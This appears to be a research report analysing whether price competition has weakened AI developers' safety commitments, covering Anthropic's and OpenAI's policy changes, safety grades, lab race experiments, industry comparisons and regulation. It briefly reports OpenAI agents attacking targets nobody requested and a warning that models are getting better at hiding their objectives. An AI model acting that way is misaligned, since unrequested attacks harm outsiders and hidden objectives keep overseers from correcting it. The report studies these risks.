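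### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models that could do more harm. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the pledge always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

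On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good.

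The policy promises no delay if a careless rival is level with Anthropic, which is when a pause would cost it the most customers.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons. But it had promised to eventually protect its models from theft by government hackers, and it turned that promise into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to explain in writing how it had contained the risks of a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

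Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. It said its existing safeguards had come at a reasonable cost, and it didn't mention prices. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

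Anthropic was more direct about competition in other statements. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on rivals' models being just as risky.

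Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards. But Williams and Freund worry that rivals will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, which would have given outsiders a figure to check.

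The change removed a possible future cost but did not make any existing safeguard cheaper. If S earns a margin of $90 million a month from a new model, a six-month pause would cost it $540 million. With a 10% chance of such a pause each year, dropping the pledge would save S an average of $54 million a year, about 5% of its safety budget. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, so an analyst should repeat the comparison with the latest one.

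### The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's defense

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

Criticism increased as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center's own charges include the February change.

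*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. A few have competing business interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Such a broad coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the statement gives no figures on Anthropic's staff, testing or spending, so it is weak evidence that the company's safety work has shrunk.

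Dario Amodei had defended Anthropic against similar criticism in October. He said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Both decisions could reduce Anthropic's sales.

On November 30 Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. An analyst should record the two measures separately, because a training delay affects later sales and a release pause affects current ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls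 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that Amodei's essay was the second part of one he published in September. The essay therefore wasn't simply an answer to the statement.

Anthropic's delay of its next model counts against the idea that price competition has stopped the company from paying for safety. The delay came during a price war, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, so investors didn't seem to mind. But Anthropic had just raised a lot of money, and a developer short of cash might have decided differently.

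### OpenAI's testing and computing

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

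This provision could weaken safeguards that OpenAI already uses, whereas Anthropic's February change left its existing safeguards in place. The provision permits a cut but isn't evidence that OpenAI has made one. Outsiders can look for the required announcement.

The evidence about testing is more direct. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, down from several months for earlier ones. One tester had been allowed six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of the later o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient.

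The number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure of how thoroughly a developer tests. If a program runs in one day the tests that ten people used to run in a month, a shorter schedule may not mean less testing. Shorter schedules matter more for dangers that testers find by using a model for a long time and trying unexpected things. An analyst should ask how many hours people spent on such tests and whether the results ever postponed a release.

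OpenAI's third change concerned computing power. In July 2023 it promised 20% of what it had secured so far to a new team that would spend four years working out how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it.

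The 20% that OpenAI promised to safety covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Even if it had kept the promise, safety's share would have fallen quickly as the company added more. After a tenfold increase, the same amount would be 2% of the total.

These reports are stronger evidence of a cut than Anthropic's new wording, because they describe what OpenAI did. But OpenAI also paused training to do safety research in September 2026, which is evidence against a cut.

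### Grades for the leading developers

Independent scores make it easier to compare developers over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, safety policies and protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, which five companies answered. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

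| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026, with score | Commitments and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Dropped its pause pledge; detailed policy |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Requirements can depend on rivals; broadest testing |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Effectively voided its pause commitment; policy covers more risks |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Weakened its pause commitment; tests more |
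| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D− (0.88) | No published policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | No published policy |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Policy doesn't bind its releases; no sign of a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | No published policy |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No published policy |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. The institute had also added indicators for serious incidents and military use and brought in a new reviewer, and either change could have moved a score that much. xAI's grade fell further, but the company had stopped answering the survey, and the grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the approach penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add their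 own safety controls.

The index can't show how developers responded to the price cuts of summer 2026, because its evidence ends on June 3. It does show that firms without financial strain had also retreated earlier. Google and Meta weakened their pause commitments despite their advertising profits, and xAI's grade fell despite SpaceX's financial backing.

Developers have also become less strict about whom they serve. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute. Defense contracts bring in revenue, so the companies may have been adapting to commercial pressure. But Anthropic gave up defense revenue by refusing the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped its pause pledge.

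### Testimony from staff

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). He also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

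Amodei said in an interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critical essay by Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, but State of AI notes that he considered the risk from current models low. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Neither Hubinger's statement, which is about the dangers of future AI, nor Sharma's resignation shows that Anthropic had reduced its safety work.

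Jan Leike's account of OpenAI is more useful than Coxon's for checking whether a developer cut safety. Leike had firsthand knowledge because he led the team that was promised 20% of the computing power. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Coxon worked on training models, so he was better placed to see the race than the safety budget.

People who resign in public are also not a fair sample of staff, because unhappy employees are more likely to leave, and those who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs or the value of their shares. Silence is hardest to interpret where a company restricts criticism. Anthropic says in its policy that its agreements won't stop staff from raising safety concerns, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

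### Whether low prices were the cause

A developer might weaken its safety work for several reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Expected evidence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Price competition | Lower spending on staff, testing or filters, mostly where margins fell | Little public information |
| Race for capability | Shorter testing and weaker pause pledges, even at rich firms | OpenAI's testing; pledges at four developers |
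| Politics | Weaker voluntary promises, but stronger policies where laws require them | Anthropic's stated reasons; fuller policies as US and EU deadlines approached |
| Better knowledge | New methods that work as well or better, with published results | Anthropic's cheaper filters; its doubts about thresholds |
| A share listing | Changes near the sale, mainly in public statements | Anthropic's prospectus |

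The race for capability best explains the known retreats, because a developer that pauses falls behind whether prices are high or low. A price war can even make a pause cheaper. If it halves S's margin on a new model from $90 million to $45 million a month, a six-month pause costs $270 million instead of $540 million. The exception is a developer so short of cash that it couldn't survive six months without the new model.

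Anthropic was not in financial trouble when it dropped its pledge, since its cash flow was positive in that half-year. The price cuts of summer 2026 also could not have caused either company's change, because they came months after Anthropic's and more than a year after OpenAI's.

Earlier price competition is harder to rule out for OpenAI. In January 2025, three months before OpenAI revised its framework, DeepSeek released its R1 model at less than a twentieth of the price of OpenAI's comparable o1. But R1 was also a sign that rivals were catching up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising to bring some releases forward, which fits a race for capability at least as well as it fits price competition.

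The planned share sale may have affected what Anthropic said about safety. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI. That is a reason to move fast even if prices never fall.

Detecting the effect of prices would require testing budgets for individual models. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on testing a cheap model and the same on an expensive one. A year later, the cheap model's price has fallen by 80% and the expensive one's hasn't changed. The developer now spends $8 million on testing the cheap model's successor and $17 million on the expensive one's. Automation might explain a $3 million drop in both budgets. The further $9 million drop in the cheap model's budget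 might be evidence of price pressure.

The developer might also have learned that cheap models are less dangerous and need less testing. An analyst could check this by looking at a rival that kept the price of its cheap model the same. If that rival cut its testing just as much, prices probably weren't the cause. Internal messages in which staff justify a safety cut by pointing to a lower margin would be stronger evidence that prices were the cause. Developers publish neither these messages nor their testing budgets, so a regulator would have to demand them.

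## Comparing with laboratory games and other industries

Researchers can measure the effect of competitive pressure on safety more easily outside the AI industry. In a laboratory game, they can see every choice the players make. For airlines, workplaces and nuclear plants, they can match decades of accident records with the owners' finances.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earn more points in that round:

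| Player's choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so games average nine rounds. The player who is further ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie split them. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps the points from each round and never faces a setback.

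Suppose each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, and let *p* be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, two safe players each expect 50 + 9 × 1, or 59 points. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival expects (1 − *p*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4), or 121.6 × (1 − *p*). Safe play by both is therefore stable only if *p* is at least 0.52. Two unsafe players each expect 68 × (1 − *p*), and one who switched to safe play would expect 9 × 0.6, or 5.4. Unsafe play by both is therefore stable until *p* reaches 0.92. Between 0.52 and 0.92, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. Two safe players expect more points than two unsafe players once *p* is above 0.13, so players can get stuck in the worse outcome when *p* is between 0.13 and 0.92.

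These thresholds no longer apply if players can react to each other. Suppose one player is unsafe in the first round and then copies a rival who is always safe. That player wins by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, the chance of a setback is 6.7%, and that player expects about 103 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han found that always being safe is not stable at any of their three risk levels when players can use such strategies. At the 90% risk level, the stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival.

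Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, they made unsafe choices 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support this. A player's appetite for risk, measured with a gamble before the race, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

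For a player who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. If the player would otherwise have been unsafe half the time, that raises the share to 66%. After an adjustment for some pairs being more unsafe overall than others, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The adjustment may also remove some real copying, since two players who copy each other end up behaving alike.

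The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

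The experiment also can't show how much competition adds to unsafe behavior, because every player had a rival and the same prize. Nobody could run out of money or leave, so the results concern how players adapt, not which ones survive. They suggest that one developer's cut to safety could lead a rival to cut too, even if neither is short of cash.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

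The next table shows how often people and five of the models made unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

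The Gemini models responded to the risk more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded most, making unsafe choices in almost every round at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%. People also differed far more from each other than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the sequences of choices into 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among people, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

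Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models were unsafe. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The points for each round also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more rivals.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race.

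An analyst could therefore get almost any level of recklessness from a simulated AI race by changing the model or the prompt. Results from human players are a better guide to companies run by people, although someone playing online for a few pounds faces much less pressure than the head of an AI company.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a closer comparison, because many have lost money while competing on price. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

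A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the accident rates of the early 1980s. The basic estimate falls just short of significance at the 5% level, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. Good managers, who might be better at both profit and safety, are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Adaptation would also produce this link between an airline's margin and its accidents over time.

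The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the same rise in margin was associated with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines and 13% fewer at medium-sized ones. She found no clear effect at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. If close inspection is the reason, a large AI developer without an inspector wouldn't have the same protection.

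Rose's data also show no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the United States stopped regulating air fares. Price competition may therefore do little harm to safety on average, while still making the airlines that lose most from it less safe.

Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to Brigham Young University's announcement. Each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Accidents were most likely near the target, where a small saving could decide whether an airline met it. Rose's method looked for a steady rise or fall in accidents as profits grew, so it could not have found this peak in the middle.

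Rose's results imply that firm S becomes less safe as its losses grow, whereas Madsen's imply that the danger is greatest when S has almost met a condition for new funding, such as reducing its yearly loss to $4 billion. An analyst could test Madsen's prediction by checking whether developers shorten their testing just before a funding round or a quarterly report.

### Debt and workplace injuries

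Accidents can become more common when a firm is short of cash, even if preventing them would save it money. In 2016, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw compared injury rates at American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injuries rose with a company's debt. They also rose after its cash flow fell and declined after its cash flow improved. Cohn and Wardlaw used several events that changed companies' access to cash for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes a causal link more likely than a simple correlation would.

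Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Skimping on safety may therefore hurt a company's owners later, even though it saves money this year. S could be in the same position. It should pay for a $100 million testing program that would bring in $150 million of sales over the next three years, but it can't if it will run out of money in six months.

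### Why competition may have made nuclear plants safer

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors utilities sold with changes at those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales.

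Hausman (2014), writing on a London School of Economics blog, lists falls in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Safety improved even though the plants were running more, which could have increased the number of accidents. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points.

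Hausman's explanation is that owners lose sales during an outage. Regulated utilities could charge customers enough to cover their costs, so they lost less when a plant stopped. After deregulation, shareholders bore the loss. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of Davis and Wolfram's work, puts the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000. At that rate, a 30-day shutdown would cost an owner about $86 million before any repairs, so maintenance that prevents one can easily pay for itself.

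However, the improvement may be small. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The cautious conclusion is that competition didn't make the plants measurably less safe, while the evidence that it made them safer is weaker.

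These plants also weren't in a price war like the one between AI developers. Their owners earned large profits because the plants produced power far more cheaply than the coal and gas plants they competed with, and a war of attrition would remove those profits. Hausman warns that the result might not hold for a plant that is about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect may skip repairs. S is in that position if it expects to leave the market soon.

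### Who bears the harm, how soon it shows, and who inspects

Competition can help or hurt safety, depending largely on who bears the harm, how soon the harm appears, and whether an inspector can intervene. Suppose S is considering a precaution that costs $10 million a year.

If the precaution prevents outages, S itself would bear the harm of skipping it. Suppose the precaution lowers the yearly chance of a month-long outage from 30% to 10%, and S earns a margin of $90 million a month. The precaution then saves S an average of $18 million a year, so S pays for it. But if a price war halves the margin, the saving falls to $9 million and S has a reason to stop, so the incentive that Hausman describes weakens as prices fall.

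If the precaution guards against a disaster, most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on outsiders. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $100 million a year to society. But S's owners can lose at most the $20 billion they could sell the firm for, so the precaution is worth at most $20 million a year to them.

Delay reduces this further. If the harm appears five years after the mistake and S has a 20% chance of leaving the market each year, S has only a 33% chance of still being there to suffer the loss. The precaution is then worth less than $7 million to S's owners, and they won't pay for it. A price war that makes exit more likely therefore weakens the motive to prevent harms, especially those that take years to appear.

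An inspector can restore S's motive to take the precaution. If the inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that it is missing and would then stop S's sales for a month, skipping it costs S an average of $45 million. With half the margin, skipping it costs $22.5 million, which is still more than the precaution costs. Hausman considers such a regulator essential to her result, because owners feared that the authorities would shut down an unsafe plant.

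*Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that, in the same industry, reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review had fewer safety events once they were running, even after allowing for many other differences between plants. A longer review isn't always more thorough, but the result suggests that time spent on checks before a release isn't simply wasted.

| Setting | Who bears the harm | When it shows | Inspector | Result |
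|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race experiment | The winner | End of the game | None | Unsafe choices common at every risk level |
| Airlines | Passengers, crew and the airline | At once | FAA | More accidents after low profits, mainly at smaller airlines |
| Workplaces | Employees and, in part, the owner | Usually at once | Government inspectors | More injuries when cash is short |
| Nuclear outages | The owner | At once | Nuclear regulator | No measurable loss of safety, possibly a gain |

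### Which conditions hold for AI

Some AI failures resemble a nuclear outage. If a coding model deletes a customer's files or stops working for a day, the customer notices and can switch to a rival. Competition should reduce such failures as long as the developer still earns a good margin on the sales it would lose. For the same reason, Tsoy's product firms invest in preventing accidents that cost them money.

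The comparison fails for rare harms to outsiders, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped to make. The attack may happen years after the model's release, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. None of the studies measures this kind of harm. Even Hausman couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer fires and unplanned power changes were also less likely to have one.

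This assumption is harder to defend for AI. The maintenance that keeps a reactor running may also help prevent a meltdown, but making a coding model more reliable does little to stop it from helping an attacker, and may make it more useful to one. A developer's record on outages and customer complaints is therefore poor evidence of how well it guards against disasters.

AI developers also have more freedom than nuclear operators to judge their own safety. Under their published policies, Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Customers who discover unsafe practices could partly replace an inspector. In the theoretical race in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a team that customers catch being unsafe earns nothing from its product in that round. But customers can't easily discover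 that a developer skipped a test of whether its model gives weapons instructions, especially if nothing has gone wrong yet.

There is also too little AI data to repeat Rose's study. Her sample covers 726 airline-years and almost 1,000 accidents, an average of 1.35 per airline-year. Five leading AI developers would need about 145 years to provide as many firm-years. Even with that many accidents, Rose had to combine fatal and nonfatal ones, because there were too few fatal ones for precise estimates.

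Near misses, such as a model giving dangerous instructions during a test, would provide more data, but they can be misleading. Among the largest airlines, Rose found that higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, but she warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. Similarly, a developer that tests thoroughly would find more problems than one that tests little. A regulator would need to run the same tests on all developers' models before comparing their near misses.

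## Choosing rules that make every developer pay for safety

If a law made firm U spend $1 billion a year on safety, as firm S already does, both firms would lose $6 billion a year and safety would no longer affect which of them leaves. If both firms' losses were known, each would have an exit rate of 6/60, or 10% a year, and the first exit would come after five years on average instead of five and a half. The law would also prevent S from trying to stay in the market by cutting its safety program below the legal minimum.

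In that model, the law costs the firms nothing on average. They lose a combined $60 billion before the first exit with or without it, but the law raises the amount of that spent on safety from $5.5 billion to $10 billion.

A lower floor would help less. If U had to spend $600 million, S's disadvantage would shrink to $400 million. With the other losses varying by $3 billion, as in the earlier example, S's chance of having the higher loss would fall from 59% to 54%.

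The disadvantage returns if a third seller escapes the law and loses only $5 billion a year. The prize would cover twelve years of its losses but only ten years of S's or U's. If firms hide their costs, S and U would both tend to leave the market before the third seller does.

### Safety laws in Europe and the United States

| Law | Main duties | Who must comply | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
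| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Developers that offer very large models in the EU, wherever they are based | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines a year later |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and critical incidents | Mainly developers of very large models with over $500 million in sales | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
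| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |

The American laws barely change what U pays, because U can comply by publishing a thin framework and following it. If that takes 20 people at $1 million each, S's disadvantage falls from $1 billion to $980 million. The laws are more useful to an analyst, who can compare a developer's published promises from year to year and check them against its incident reports.

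Amodei described both laws, and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation in a June 2026 essay. Anthropic had supported all three, but he now wanted binding rules, like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, that would require technical testing of the most advanced models.

The European law is closer to a real floor because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. The fine alone may be too small to deter violations. If U sells $20 billion a year, it would pay at most $600 million. If regulators caught U every second year, ignoring the law would each year cost it $300 million on average and save it up to $1 billion. But the European Commission can also order a model off the market. If Europe brings in a fifth of U's sales at a 40% margin, a year's exclusion would cost U $1.6 billion.

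A federal law could raise the minimum safety requirements for American developers or remove them. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with a federal standard, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal bill with risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. He wants the bill to let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that any override of state rules for the most advanced models should be very narrow.

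For now, the main national measure is a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A firm like U could sign the accord and still spend little on safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

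### Liability and insurance

Under liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes and decides how much to spend on prevention. Suppose that going without S's safety program raises U's yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster by 1.2 percentage points. That adds $1.2 billion a year in expected harm. If U were certain to pay for all of the harm it caused, it would save money by adopting the $1 billion program.

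But a court can't collect more than a firm owns. If U has $20 billion, the added risk costs it at most $240 million a year. Once a price war reduces its assets to $5 billion, the cost is at most $60 million. Liability therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as the contest goes on. It also has little effect on a foreign developer whose assets the court can't reach, or on any developer when victims can't prove which model an attacker used.

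In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei favors liability based on fault. Developers would pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, and obeying a safety law wouldn't by itself protect them. This rule helps S, which would pay for its safety program but not for accidents that happened despite reasonable care. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough.

Compulsory insurance could make up for U's limited assets. If U had to carry $50 billion of cover, the expected payout for its added risk would be $600 million a year, and an insurer would have to charge at least that much. The insurer would also have to distinguish U from S. If it charged each of them $300 million, S would still be $1 billion a year worse off than U.

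According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company may become less able to tell how well aligned its models are, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. If insurers lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, as the prospectus also warned, a law requiring full cover would amount to a ban.

A government could instead require less cover, or make developers share the cost of a disaster at any one of them, as American law does for nuclear plant operators. Sharing would give developers a reason to watch each other, but S would pay part of the cost of U's accidents.

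### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Developers could also agree to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed this in September for two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

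1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety work, including how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants all developers to slow down, but not to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. Because every developer would slow down, none would have to give up its commercial position.

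The proposal won quick support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step (*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators.

There has been less progress on the second step. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would admit evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic went somewhat further and announced a six-week training delay.

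### When a leader would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never restart. In this one, each firm can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits forever. Racing means advancing at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

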